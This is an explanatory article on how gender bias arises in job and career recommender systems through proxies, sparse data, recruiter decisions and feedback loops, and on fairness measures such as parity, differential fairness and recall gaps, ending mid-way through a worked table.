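# Gender bias in job and career recommender systems: how it arises from training data and what the proposed remedies do

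## How job recommenders work and what gender bias means in them

A job recommender is software that picks a short, ordered list of vacancies, occupations or courses of study for one person. Job boards such as LinkedIn and Indeed run them, and public employment services in several European countries have built or tested their own. Most recommenders learn from records of what earlier users clicked on, applied for or ended up doing. Those records differ between women and men, so the recommendations can differ too, even when the software never receives anyone's gender. Researchers discuss these differences as gender bias.

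A recommender that has learned from Facebook users may suggest different college majors to a woman and a man who like most of the same books, films and bands. If she follows the page for Barbie dolls and he does not, for example, it may rank nursing first for her and computer science first for him. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, found this pattern in the first suggestions of an ordinary recommender trained on Facebook users' likes and college majors. Computer science was among the ten majors it suggested most often to men, and nursing was among the ten it suggested most often to women. Only psychology appeared on both lists.

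### What goes in and what comes out

Job recommenders use three kinds of data. Interaction data are records of users' clicks, likes, saved adverts, applications and hires. Profiles contain what people state about themselves, such as their education, skills, past jobs and address. Job texts describe each vacancy, including its wage, hours and contract type. The French public employment service also asks people at registration for the lowest wage and longest commute they would accept, and the working hours they want.

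As Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, all the systems compute a score for each pair of person and vacancy, sort the vacancies by score and show the top few. The systems differ in what the score predicts. LinkedIn's predicts applications and saved adverts, Indeed's predicts clicks and applications, and one of the French systems predicts hires. This choice matters for gender because an application reflects what the job seeker thought worth trying, while a hire also reflects the employer's decision.

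A job can score highly without being good for the person. Bied and colleagues, who ran two field experiments with the French service, argue that the best vacancy to show someone depends on both how much she would value the job and her chance of getting it. Ranking by predicted clicks, applications or hires alone generally fails to combine the two, although ranking by predicted applications came fairly close in their experiments.

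### Learning from behaviour, from text, or from both

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on what people with similar past behaviour chose. An online shop uses it to suggest products that customers with similar tastes bought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, where their system suggests college majors based on a person's Facebook likes.

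The method starts from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds a 1 if the user clicked on or liked the item, and a 0 otherwise. The 0 is ambiguous, since the user may dislike the item or may never have come across it. The software gives every user and every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers (128 of them in the model of Islam and colleagues). The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until pairs with a 1 score high and a sample of pairs with a 0 score low. In the classic version, matrix factorisation, the score of user u for item i is

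score(u, i) = p_u · q_i + μ + b_u + b_i

Here p_u and q_i are the two embeddings, μ is the overall average, and the b terms adjust for very active users and very popular items. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Ignoring the other terms, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a job at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a job at (0.1, 0.9), so the first job would rank higher. Newer versions replace the multiplication with a neural network. Users who behave alike end up with similar embeddings, though nobody decides what any of the numbers stands for.

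Text matching needs no record of the person's past behaviour. A model turns the CV and each vacancy into embeddings, and the recommender returns the vacancies whose embeddings are nearest to the CV's. Because it relies on text, it can recommend a new vacancy before anyone has clicked on it. Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, worked with 12 million vacancy texts and 900,000 CVs. The weak point of this design is the embedding, and Yadav (2026), writing from the staffing company Randstad, warns in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* that any social bias in it feeds directly into the recommendations.

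Hybrid recommenders combine behaviour and content. LinkedIn's system makes predictions from the characteristics of the person and the vacancy, and adjusts them for individual users and recruiters once it has enough data on their behaviour. *Toward Job Recommendation for All* describes MUSE, a hybrid that Bied, Nathan and colleagues built for the French service. It takes profiles and vacancy texts as input and learns from past hires and applications which pairings lead to a job.

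MUSE works in two steps, because comparing every advert with every job seeker in detail would take too long. A fast model scores all the adverts on location, skills and general profile, and keeps the best 1,000. It is trained to score the advert that led to a hire above a random advert from the same week, by a fixed margin. A slower model then reorders the 1,000 using details of each pair, such as the distance to work and the fit between the wage the job seeker wants and the wage offered. For people who found work, the 1,000 adverts include the job they got about 82% of the time (recall at 1,000), and the final top ten include it about 30% of the time (recall at 10).

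### Why job data are sparse

The table of users and items is nearly empty for jobs, and much emptier than for films. In MovieLens, a public dataset that Islam and colleagues used, 6,040 people gave about a million film ratings, or about 165 each, but each person could state only one occupation. The Facebook users in their other dataset averaged about 185 page likes and had at most one college major.

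Records from a working employment service are even sparser. The MUSE data cover 1.2 million job seekers and 2.2 million adverts in one French region between January 2019 and September 2022. They contain 242,000 hires, about one for every eleven million possible pairs of job seeker and advert. Of the people who found a job, 96% had only one recorded hire, and about 80% of job seekers had no recorded application.

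Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, trace this to the nature of work. Any number of people can watch the same film, but a vacancy closes once somebody fills it. People leave a job site when they find work, so their histories are short. Employers often repost the same job, and the software treats it as a new item with no history.

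Designers work around the shortage by using other data. Islam and colleagues first trained a model on the plentiful likes, then adjusted it on the scarce majors. In a test that ranked each Facebook user's real major against 100 others drawn at random, the real one ranked in the top ten for 56% of users, compared with 40% when a model of the same kind learned from likes and majors together. The drawback is that likes for music, films and dolls, where a gender difference may do no harm, now influence career advice.

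Sparsity and confidentiality also limit what outsiders can study. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain (2023)*, a survey from Johannes Kepler University Linz, found that researchers in this area rely mainly on private or synthetic data. MovieLens is public, but it contains film ratings, so results on it are evidence about a technique but only weak evidence about how job seekers would fare.

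### Recommending jobs and recommending candidates

The same methods can also rank candidates for a recruiter with a post to fill. Fairness then concerns who gets onto the recruiter's list, because it has few places and a woman left off it loses her chance at that post, probably without knowing. When the system recommends jobs, each job seeker gets a separate list, and fairness concerns how women's lists differ from men's in occupation, pay or some other respect.

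Most fairness research is about recommending candidates to recruiters. Of the 22 works that the Linz survey tabulates, 15 deal with ranking candidates, six with recommending jobs and one with both. For example, *Human, Algorithm, or Both? (2026)* studied recruiters who use the Danish job board Jobindex and found that women were underrepresented among the candidates the recruiters picked, and even more so among those the algorithm suggested. Techniques from this research can be useful for job recommendation, but a rule about the share of women on a recruiter's list has no direct equivalent there, because each list contains jobs for one person.

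### Three complaints under one name

Someone who calls a job recommender biased may mean that it shows women and men different jobs, that it shows women worse jobs, or that it predicts less accurately for one group.

Gender bias is easiest to spot when a recommender suggests different jobs to women and men. Wang and colleagues built one version of their recommender that suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to male students. They had trained this version separately on women's and men's choices, so it shows how much those choices differ but provides little evidence of what a commercial system would do.

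The labour market has the same split. In a March 2026 brief, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, classed 19% of 436 occupations as dominated by women, 20% as dominated by men and 61% as mixed, according to People Matters' *Women face higher risks from Gen AI in the workplace, ILO report*. Women cluster in clerical and administrative work, and men in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, according to the ILO release on eTrade for all. A recommender that copied past choices perfectly would copy this pattern too. People disagree about whether that is a fault. Islam and colleagues accept that equal recommendation rates make sense only where preferences have no legitimate link to gender, and they accept that film preferences can have such a link. For careers, they aim for equal rates because they think the existing gaps need correcting.

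The complaint that recommenders show women worse jobs is about pay, hours and contracts. Rus and colleagues found that their system, without any correction, recommended jobs with significantly lower salaries to women. Such differences also exist in the labour market. Women in the EU earn on average 11.1% less per hour than men before tax, a Eurostat figure that Yanatma (2026) translates into almost €3,900 a year for the average woman. Eurostat (2026) calls this gap unadjusted because it compares all employed women with all employed men, whatever their jobs. The European Commission attributes the gap partly to the low value placed on work that women have traditionally done, and partly to stereotypes in education, recruitment and promotion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU gender pay gap exposed as women earn 11.1% less than men*. Seo and Chung's *When AI Met Gender* reports that women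 are also overrepresented in part-time and fixed-term jobs. A part-time job isn't necessarily worse, though, since it may be exactly what a job seeker asked for.

Unequal accuracy is harder to notice from outside the system, because detecting it requires knowing which jobs people later got. If the top ten recommendations include the right job for 30% of men and 15% of women, the system is less useful to women, even if the jobs it recommends to them look attractive.

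A system can have one of these faults without the others. MUSE, for example, recommended jobs to women that paid about 0.7% less than those it recommended to men. The jobs it recommended to women were also about 17 percentage points less likely to be full-time and more than 40 points less likely to be in male-dominated sectors. Yet its recall at 10 was higher for women, at 31% against 29% for men, so someone checking only accuracy would have concluded that the system favoured women. Bied and colleagues tentatively suggest that women's choices are easier to predict because women give more weight to distance from home. The pay difference may look small because the service mostly handles jobs near the minimum wage. Most of these raw gaps narrow when women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications are compared.

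The reverse can also happen. Suppose a site shows everyone the same ten popular vacancies. Women and men see identical jobs at identical pay, but the list predicts women's choices poorly if most of the ten are jobs that men go on to take. A system could also steer women towards accounting and men towards surveying with equal salaries, hours and accuracy, so that the only remaining objection is that the jobs are different.

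### Gender as the studies record it

Nearly all of this research treats gender as having two values. Islam and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the MUSE study codes gender as 0 or 1. The 16,619 Facebook users whose data Wang and colleagues used to build their recommender included no non-binary people. When the team tested the system on 202 students, 2% (four people) identified as non-binary. The team gave them the debiased version because the gender-aware one existed only in female and male forms. Definitions of gender bias can cover more than two genders, and the Linz survey sets out a parity condition for male, female and non-binary job seekers. Small samples are a harder problem, since four people are too few for any statistical comparison.

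Many datasets do not record gender, so researchers have to estimate it, often from first names. Vladimirova, Diemert and Pavone (2024) had no access to users' gender when they prepared *FairJob*, a public dataset of job advertising, so they supplied a proxy estimate. Any such estimate puts some people in the wrong group, and random mistakes make a gap between the groups look smaller than it is. If the two groups are the same size and one person in ten in each is misclassified, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8. Mistakes in estimates from first names are unlikely to be random, because these estimates are least accurate for names that both sexes use and names that are rare in the country concerned.

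## How gender imbalance in the data reaches the recommendations

A recommender that never receives anyone's gender can still infer it from proxies, which are other information correlated with gender. Some proxies, such as Facebook likes, look harmless. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey, describes research in which models trained on these likes predicted people's gender, age, religion and political views.

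Job records also contain proxies for gender. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) studied MUSE, the French recommender trained on past hires. MUSE has no gender field, but a separate model could guess job seekers' gender with about 88% accuracy from details such as their education, the occupation and wage they wanted, and whether they were looking for part-time work.

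### How a page like becomes a gender gap

In a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, 20 men and five women are developers, while five men and 20 women are nurses. Everyone else is spread across many other jobs, with only a few people in each. A certain Facebook page appeals to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Within each gender, liking the page is unrelated to a person's job, so a male nurse is just as likely to like it as a male developer.

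| Group | Developers | Nurses | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| 100 women | 5 | 20 | 75 |
| 100 people who like the page | 17 | 8 | 75 |
| 100 people who do not | 8 | 17 | 75 |

Of the 25 developers, 17 like the page: 16 of the 20 men (80%) and one of the five women (20%). Because men are more likely than women to like the page and most of the developers are men, liking it also predicts being a developer, even though the page has no connection with the work.

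A system that shows each person only the most likely job will show "developer" to everyone who likes the page and "nurse" to everyone who doesn't. So 80% of men and 20% of women see "developer". The gap between men and women grows from 15 percentage points in the data to 60 in the recommendations.

This system never had a gender field, so deleting one could not close the gap. More proxies would widen it. With three independent pages of the same kind, the system would show "developer" to about 90% of men and 10% of women.

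The system amplifies the gap because it recommends only the likeliest job. If it instead drew each person's recommendation at random according to the percentages in the table, someone who liked the page would have a 17% chance of seeing "developer". About 15% of men and 10% of women would then see it, a smaller gap than the one in the data. Liking the page is a fairly weak clue, raising the chance of "developer" from 8% to 17%, but when the system always chooses the likeliest job, everyone who liked the page sees "developer" and nobody else does. The gap also depends on the length of the list. If the system showed everyone their two likeliest jobs, every list would contain both "developer" and "nurse", and only the order would differ.

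### The jobs people already hold

The page affects the recommendations only because more men than women in the example are developers. If both occupations were evenly split between men and women, people who liked the page would have the same mix of jobs as people who didn't, and the system would learn nothing from it.

The split between women's and men's occupations carries over into the records that recommenders learn from. Fawaz (2019), the technical lead of LinkedIn's job recommendation team, reports in *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* that hiring in LinkedIn's data tilted towards men in technology and telecommunications, and towards women in healthcare, education and government.

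In *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2021) use one step to correct for gender proxies in people's likes and another to correct for the gender imbalance in careers. Correcting only the likes would leave a model that still learns from that imbalance.

Some proxies are also real qualifications. A job seeker with a nursing diploma is more likely to be a woman, but a recommender needs to take the diploma into account because an unqualified person cannot take the job. Designers can't drop the diploma as easily as the Facebook page from the example, which they could remove without losing anything except the link with gender.

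### Patterns learned from too few people

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data as general rules. Job data is sparse, which makes overfitting likely.

If women and men enter an occupation equally often but the data includes only six people in it, there is a 22% chance that at least five of them are of the same gender. A flexible model may then learn that the occupation suits that gender, even though the imbalance arose by chance. Across thousands of rare occupations, many such imbalances will occur.

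Islam and colleagues warn that overfitting on sparse career data often amplifies existing bias. Chance alone would push some jobs towards women and others towards men, without following any stereotype. A likely reason for the amplification is that when a job has few holders, their gender may be one of the few things they visibly share, so the model relies on it heavily. Simplifying the model carries its own risk, because Fawaz notes that a model with too few parameters or features cannot represent people's behaviour properly, even with more data.

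### When one group supplies most of the data

In collaborative filtering, a group that supplies most of the data can shape what everyone else sees. In the nearest-neighbour method, for example, the software finds a set number of people, say 50, whose past choices overlap most with a user's. It then recommends what those neighbours chose, giving more weight to the most similar ones. If most users are men, many of a woman's neighbours are likely to be men.

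Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) tested the effect in *Crank up the volume*, using film ratings from 981 men and 278 women. Of the action films and romances they chose, about 72% of the men's choices were action films, while the women's were almost evenly split. Two nearest-neighbour methods recommended more action films to both groups than their choices justified, so the women's recommendations favoured action even though their choices did not.

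Two forms of matrix factorisation, by contrast, pushed both groups towards an even split between the genres, but they were much less accurate. Their NDCG, a score for ranked lists in which higher is better, was 0.20 and 0.17, compared with 0.57 and 0.52 for the nearest-neighbour methods. A recommender that barely tailors its lists to individual users will also show little difference between women and men. More encouragingly, the most accurate method, which scored 0.62, matched the women's own tastes more closely than either nearest-neighbour method did.

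An algorithm that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work on book ratings in which matrix factorisation strengthened gender imbalance more than nearest-neighbour methods did. Mansoury and Burke (2019) report in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* that an algorithm can amplify or reverse the biases in its data.

Having equal numbers of women and men in the data would not solve the problem. In *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018) ran a nearest-neighbour recommender on the same film data. The recommender gave women 17% more action films than their own choices implied. When the researchers kept only 278 randomly chosen men, to match the number of women, the figure was still 11%.

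A group's influence on recommendations depends on the strength of its preferences as well as its size. In a test with simulated users, Tsintzou and colleagues mixed a group that strongly preferred one category of items with a group that had no preference. The recommender pushed the neutral group towards the other group's preferred category, even when that other group made up only 5% of users. A job site could similarly steer women or men with varied interests towards the jobs favoured by a smaller group with more uniform interests.

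### Wording in CVs and vacancies

Recommenders that match text can pick up gender from the words people use, as *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2021) explains. Suppose women describe themselves as patient more often than men do. Software that compares CVs by their keywords will then rate women's CVs as more similar to one another, and may recommend to each woman jobs that other women applied for. It may also match the word "patient" directly with vacancies that require patience.

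Many text-matching systems give rare words more weight than common ones. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) suggest that this could make phrases such as "maternity leave" especially influential, because they appear in relatively few adverts and are strongly associated with women. Language models can add further associations from their training text.

In some languages a job title reveals gender. In Spanish, the word for teacher is *profesor* for a man and *profesora* for a woman. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) proposes testing a system by entering both forms of a title and comparing the two ranked lists of jobs. If the system is fair in this respect, the lists will be the same.

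Zhang and Kuhn looked for the effect of text matching on live job boards. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles on the four largest boards in China, in pairs that were identical except for gender and a name to match it. Jobs shown only to the woman in a pair contained more stereotypically female wording than jobs shown only to the man. This was true even before the profiles had been used to apply for any jobs and before recruiters could react to them. At that stage, the boards had only the content of the profiles to use, so their software must have been using the stated gender, a practice China permits.

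The experiment therefore shows that boards link gender to the wording of adverts. It provides little evidence about proxies for gender, because the boards had the candidates' gender directly. It also cannot show how much the wording of real CVs contributes, because the two CVs in each pair used the same words.

### Recruiters' past decisions

If employers have tended to reject women for certain jobs, the hiring records will show few women in them, and a model trained on these records will give women low scores for those jobs.

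Some job boards also track which CVs recruiters open or download, and this can affect recommendations much faster. Zhang writes that if a recruiter keeps ignoring applications from women, the software may stop showing that vacancy to other women. It may also rate the women who applied as unlikely to get similar jobs and stop showing them those jobs, even though the employers offering those jobs have made no decision.

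Recruiters' choices do not always follow gender stereotypes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, the study of the Danish board Jobindex, found that women were over-represented among the candidates recruiters contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. Men were over-represented in the most female-dominated categories more often than women were in the most male-dominated ones. A model trained on those contacts could learn to favour men even for jobs that mostly attract women.

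Bied and colleagues compared MUSE's recommendations with actual hires and found that it reproduced the gender gaps in its training data but did not widen them. They looked at women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications, all of whom had found work. The women were 14 percentage points less likely than the men to have been hired into a male-dominated occupation. The gap was 6 points in MUSE's top recommendations. The women's jobs paid 1.0% less than the men's among the hires and 0.5% less among the recommendations, although the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

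This result differs from the worked example, in which a 15-point gap grew to 60, probably because MUSE has much better information than a single page like. It uses the occupation people want, their skills and the distance to work, which are strong indicators of which job suits a person, regardless of gender. A system that always picks the top item risks amplifying a gap, but how much it does so depends on what other information it has.

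It is harder to tell whether the gaps in hires came from employers or job seekers. Among people whose applications were on record, women's applications were also 14 percentage points less likely than men's to be for male-dominated occupations. Employers therefore seem to have added little to a difference that already existed when people applied. But people may avoid applying where they expect rejection, so the difference in applications could itself reflect past discrimination.

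### The feedback loop

A running recommender influences the data that will train its next version, because people can click only on the jobs they are shown. Fawaz explains that LinkedIn gets no feedback on jobs it does not display, and that collecting more data in the same way does not fix this. People also click more on jobs near the top of the page, whatever those jobs are.

Suppose women and men are equally interested in becoming developers, but a site shows the suggestion to 80 men and 20 women. If one in ten people in each group clicks on it, the site records eight clicks from men and two from women. A model trained on those clicks would learn that men are four times as interested. Dividing each group's clicks by the number of people in that group who saw the suggestion would correct the mistake here, but it cannot help with jobs that a group never sees.

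The loop can also hide its effects. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that the same clicks often end up in the data used to test the system. The recommender then looks better than it is, because it scores well by predicting clicks on its own suggestions. Showing some items at random helps to avoid this. LinkedIn has used randomisation when collecting data, and Vladimirova and colleagues advise measuring the performance of job adverts only on displays where their positions were random.

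*What simulations have found*

Researchers usually study the loop by simulation, because few can experiment on a live platform for long. Tsintzou and colleagues created 1,000 users in two equal groups and 1,000 items in two equal categories. Each group preferred a different category. In every round, a nearest-neighbour recommender suggested ten items to each user. Users accepted about seven on average, and the accepted items went into the data for the next round.

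The change over five rounds depended on how strong the preferences were at the start. When each group initially made 60% of its choices in its favourite category, that share hardly changed. Weaker preferences faded, while stronger ones grew and the groups' choices diverged.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by contrast, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) found that over repeated rounds, recommendations concentrated more and more on popular films, and women's and men's profiles became more alike. They started from the real ratings of 4,331 men and 1,709 women in the MovieLens film data and ran three algorithms for 20 rounds. Simulated users picked films from their recommendations and were more likely to pick those near the top. Both effects appeared under all three algorithms.

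As the profiles converged, women's moved much further from where they had started than men's did, because men had supplied about three-quarters of the ratings and the popular films were largely their choices. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the profiles changed, not anyone's taste. A woman whose profile had shifted this way would get recommendations that suited her less well.

A feedback loop can push women and men apart or pull women towards men's choices. The first outcome is more likely when the groups are similar in size and have strong, opposite preferences, and the second when one group is much larger. Many occupations are more segregated than film genres, which might make the first outcome more likely. But the 60% threshold comes from one algorithm and invented users, and there is no good reason to expect the same figure for jobs.

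Even a recommender that starts out unbiased can become biased if its decisions change what people do. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates two groups and a system whose initial predictions are correct. Each positive decision makes a positive outcome 20% more likely, and each negative one makes it 20% less likely. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, the system overestimates one group by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and underestimates the other by the same amount.

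*How much of this applies to jobs*

Very little of the simulation evidence on feedback loops uses job data. The work described so far relies on film ratings or invented users. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) models online shopping and finds that individuals buy a wider range of products while total demand concentrates on fewer of them. It calls the evidence on feedback loops sparse and often contradictory. This is a reason for caution about broad statements such as the claim in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that disadvantaged users receive progressively poorer recommendations.

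Profiles may change simply because people keep accepting recommendations, even if nobody retrains the model. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026), which simulates visits to places in a city, separates this effect from that of retraining by running each algorithm a second time without retraining it. Neither Tsintzou and colleagues nor Mansoury and colleagues made this comparison, so their results do not show how much of the change came from retraining.

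*Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022) simulates an employment service that predicts who will struggle to find work and chooses their training accordingly. This is the simulation closest to the job market, although it models help for unemployed people rather than recommendations. One of two groups has lower skills on average, and the service can observe only part of each person's skills.

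When the service ignored which group people belonged to, the skill gap between the groups stayed about the same in nearly every version of the simulation. When it used group membership, the gap shrank in every version, though never to zero. In most versions, people with poor predicted prospects received longer training, and using group membership directed more of it to the disadvantaged group. But the service can then misjudge a well-qualified person because of her group. The data were simulated, but the result is another reason to doubt that deleting the gender field makes a system fair.

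The best evidence from real job boards comes from the later stages of Zhang and Kuhn's experiment. The fictitious job seekers, paired as one woman and one man, each applied to their top ten recommendations three times, at two-week intervals. The share of recommendations that differed within a pair rose from 9.7% to 17.6%. Most of this growth had no clear gender pattern, and the gaps in pay, education, experience, company size and stereotypically male wording showed no significant trend. Only the gap in stereotypically female wording grew, from just over 0.04 standard deviations to just over 0.10.

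That gap grew most in the first two weeks, before the profiles had applied for any jobs. Recruiters could already view the profiles, which suggests that recruiters' reactions played a part.

Zhang and Kuhn conclude that applications and recruiters' reactions added relatively little to the gaps that were there from the start. But their experiment covers only what happened to these profiles over eight weeks. If a board had trained its matching software on years of earlier applications and hiring decisions, that history would already have affected the recommendations on the first day, and Zhang and Kuhn would have counted its effect as part of content matching. The profiles also ignored the lists of similar jobs that all four boards display immediately after an application. Three of the boards let people apply to everything on such a list with one click, so a real job seeker could repeat the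 cycle of recommendation and application much faster than the fictitious ones did.

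## Ways of measuring gender bias in a list of jobs

Researchers measure gender bias in several ways, and the same recommender can be fair by one measure and biased by another. Some measures compare how often women and men see a job. Others compare how accurate the lists are for each group, or check whether changing only the stated gender changes the list. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), a thesis on the weaknesses of such measures, notes that no standard checklist exists for judging them.

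### How often women and men see a job

Demographic parity is the condition that women and men see each job equally often:

P(sees the job | woman) = P(sees the job | man)

Checking for parity requires only the lists and people's gender, not data on what jobs they wanted or what they did later, but parity is not evidence that the jobs suit the people who see them.

Parity can also hold on average but fail for individual jobs. A site might show women mostly nursing jobs and men mostly engineering jobs, yet show both groups the same number in total. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a 2023 survey, therefore distinguishes item-level parity from global-level parity.

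Few systems achieve exact parity, so researchers also need to measure how far a system falls short. Differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) introduced in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, uses the ratio between the two groups' rates. Its value, epsilon (ε), is the smallest number for which

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | woman) / P(outcome | man) ≤ e^ε

holds for every outcome. For a single job, the outcomes are seeing it and not seeing it.

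Suppose a site recommends a job to 120 of 1,000 men and 30 of 1,000 women. The rates are 12% and 3%, so the ratio is 4 and ε is ln 4, or about 1.39. The shares who do not see the job, 88% and 97%, are much closer together and do not affect the result. A US guideline treats it as evidence of discrimination if a disadvantaged group gets a favourable outcome less than 80% as often as an advantaged one. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

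If no women at all saw the job, ε would be infinite. Islam and colleagues avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small constant α to the counts:

smoothed rate = (number who see the job + α) / (group size + 2α)

With α = 1, ε in the example barely changes, from 1.39 to 1.36. If only four men and one woman had seen the job, smoothing would cut it from 1.39 to 0.92.

Because epsilon is based on a ratio, it can make a small gap look large. Rates of 0.4% and 0.1% also give 1.39. Rates of 52% and 43% give only 0.19, although the gap is nine percentage points, the same as in the example. Epsilon also does not show which gender sees the job more often, or whether the job is good. Islam and colleagues average it over all jobs, so a large gap for one job can go unnoticed when many others have little or no gap.

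They also calculate ε from the model's scores, which can be much more equal than the lists people see. In the Facebook page example, the average score for "developer" was about 15% for men and 10% for women, which gives an ε of 0.44. But 80% of men and 20% of women actually saw "developer", which gives an ε of 1.39. Foulds and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a model on census data to be fair. Its ε was 0.43 based on its predicted probabilities and 1.60 based on its final decisions.

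To measure how much a system adds to existing inequality, Foulds and colleagues subtract the ε of the data from the ε of the system. They call this a more politically conservative measure, because it does not seek to correct inequality already in the data. It can also miss amplification. In the Facebook example, 20% of men and 5% of women were developers, a ratio of 4. The recommendations, at 80% for men and 20% for women, have the same ratio. The difference in ε is therefore zero, even though the gap between men and women grew from 15 percentage points to 60.

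Epsilon can measure bias across more than two groups by comparing the groups with the highest and lowest rates. In an illustrative university admissions example from Foulds and colleagues, epsilon is 0.23 between two genders but 1.51 across combinations of gender and race.

### Gaps in average scores and ranks

Non-parity unfairness compares the scores that a model gives to women and men. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, define it with one overall average for each group:

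U_par = |average score for women − average score for men|

This version has an obvious blind spot. If women's average scores are 0.8 for "nurse" and 0.2 for "developer", and men's are the reverse, both overall averages are 0.5 and the measure is zero. Wang and colleagues instead take the gap for each of the N items and then average the gaps:

U_par = (1/N) Σ_j |average score of item j for women − average score of item j for men|

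In the same example, this gives 0.6.

Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) point out in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* that even the item-by-item version can improve without changing what people see. Multiplying every score by 0.1 reduces U_par from 0.6 to 0.06, but every job keeps its place in every list. The number is also hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the scores. Wang and colleagues reported 1.14 for their gender-aware system and 1.12 for the debiased one, but readers can tell little from these values about how different the lists were.

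Epsilon has a similar weakness when researchers calculate it from scores. Adding 0.3 to every score in the Facebook example would cut epsilon from 0.44 to 0.13 without changing any list.

Krause and colleagues therefore propose a version that uses ranks:

U_par(rank) = (1/N) Σ_j |average rank of item j for women − average rank of item j for men|

The result is easier to interpret, since a value of 3.8 means that items are an average of 3.8 places apart in women's and men's lists. But few people look as far down as ranks 91 and 95, and the difference between them counts as much as that between ranks 1 and 5. Averaging can also hide differences. If a job ranks first for half the women, 99th for the other half and 50th for all the men, its average rank is 50 for both groups, so the measure is zero for that job.

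A recommender that ranks jobs at random scores perfectly on parity, epsilon and every version of non-parity, apart from chance differences. But it is useless, because with 1,000 vacancies and ten places on the list, it would include the right job only 1% of the time.

### Gaps in accuracy

Another approach is to measure accuracy separately for women and men:

recall gap = recall at k for women − recall at k for men

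The random recommender also passes this test, because its recall is 1% for both groups. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if recall is reasonably high.

Researchers can calculate the same gap with NDCG, which gives more credit when the right job is nearer the top. If each person has only one right job, and it appears at position i in the top k, the score is

NDCG = 1 / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG is zero if the right job is not in the top k. A right job in first place scores 1, one in third place 0.5 and one in tenth place 0.29. If the right job always came first for men and third for women, recall at 10 would be the same for both groups, but their NDCG would differ by 0.5.

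Both measures leave out everyone with no recorded choice or hire, and they treat past outcomes as correct. If employers used to reject women for developer jobs, a system that leaves those jobs off women's lists may score well because it predicts those rejections.

Absolute unfairness, from Yao and Huang, compares the size of the errors in a model's scores. For each item, the error is the average predicted score minus the average true score:

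U_abs = (1/N) Σ_j | |error for women on item j| − |error for men on item j| |

The measure ignores the direction of the errors. In Yao and Huang's example, a model that recommends courses underestimates female students' interest by 0.5 points and overestimates male students' interest by 0.5. Absolute unfairness is zero, although the women may miss courses they would enjoy. Yao and Huang's value unfairness keeps the direction:

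U_val = (1/N) Σ_j |error for women on item j − error for men on item j|

In the same example, it is 1.0. Neither measure detects errors that cancel out within a group. If a model scores a job two points too high for half the women and two points too low for the rest, the average error for women is zero.

Improving one measure can make another worse. Yao and Huang trained a model on simulated course ratings to reduce non-parity, which fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but value unfairness rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

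### Changing only the stated gender

In a counterfactual test, researchers change only the stated gender and compare the lists, as Zhang and Kuhn did with their paired profiles. Their basic measure is the set difference rate:

set difference rate = jobs that only the woman sees / length of her list

If the two lists have ten jobs each and share nine, the rate is 10%. The rate doesn't depend on the order of the jobs. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* instead uses rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to agreement near the top of the lists.

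The two profiles in the test have identical qualifications, so researchers do not need to adjust for differences in skill. But the jobs that only the woman sees may be just as good as those that only the man sees, so Zhang and Kuhn also compare the pay, required experience and wording of these jobs. The man's jobs paid 1.5% more than the woman's among those that only one of them saw, but only 0.2% more across the full lists.

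The result also depends on what is compared. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) reports that the jobs ChatGPT-5 suggested to fictitious women and men did not differ significantly, but the adjectives it used to describe the women and men did.

The main weakness of the test is that a recommender without a gender field passes automatically, even if it relies on proxies.

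### Comparing women and men with the same search criteria

The conditional gap is the difference between the recommendations given to women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications. In this invented example, the only criterion is whether someone wants full-time or part-time work, and pay is the average hourly wage of the recommended jobs.

| | Share of men | Pay for men | Share of women | Pay for women |
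|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want full-time work | 80% | €15.00 | 40% | €14.50 |
| Want part-time work | 20% | €12.00 | 60% | €11.50 |
| Everyone | 100% | €14.40 | 100% | €12.70 |

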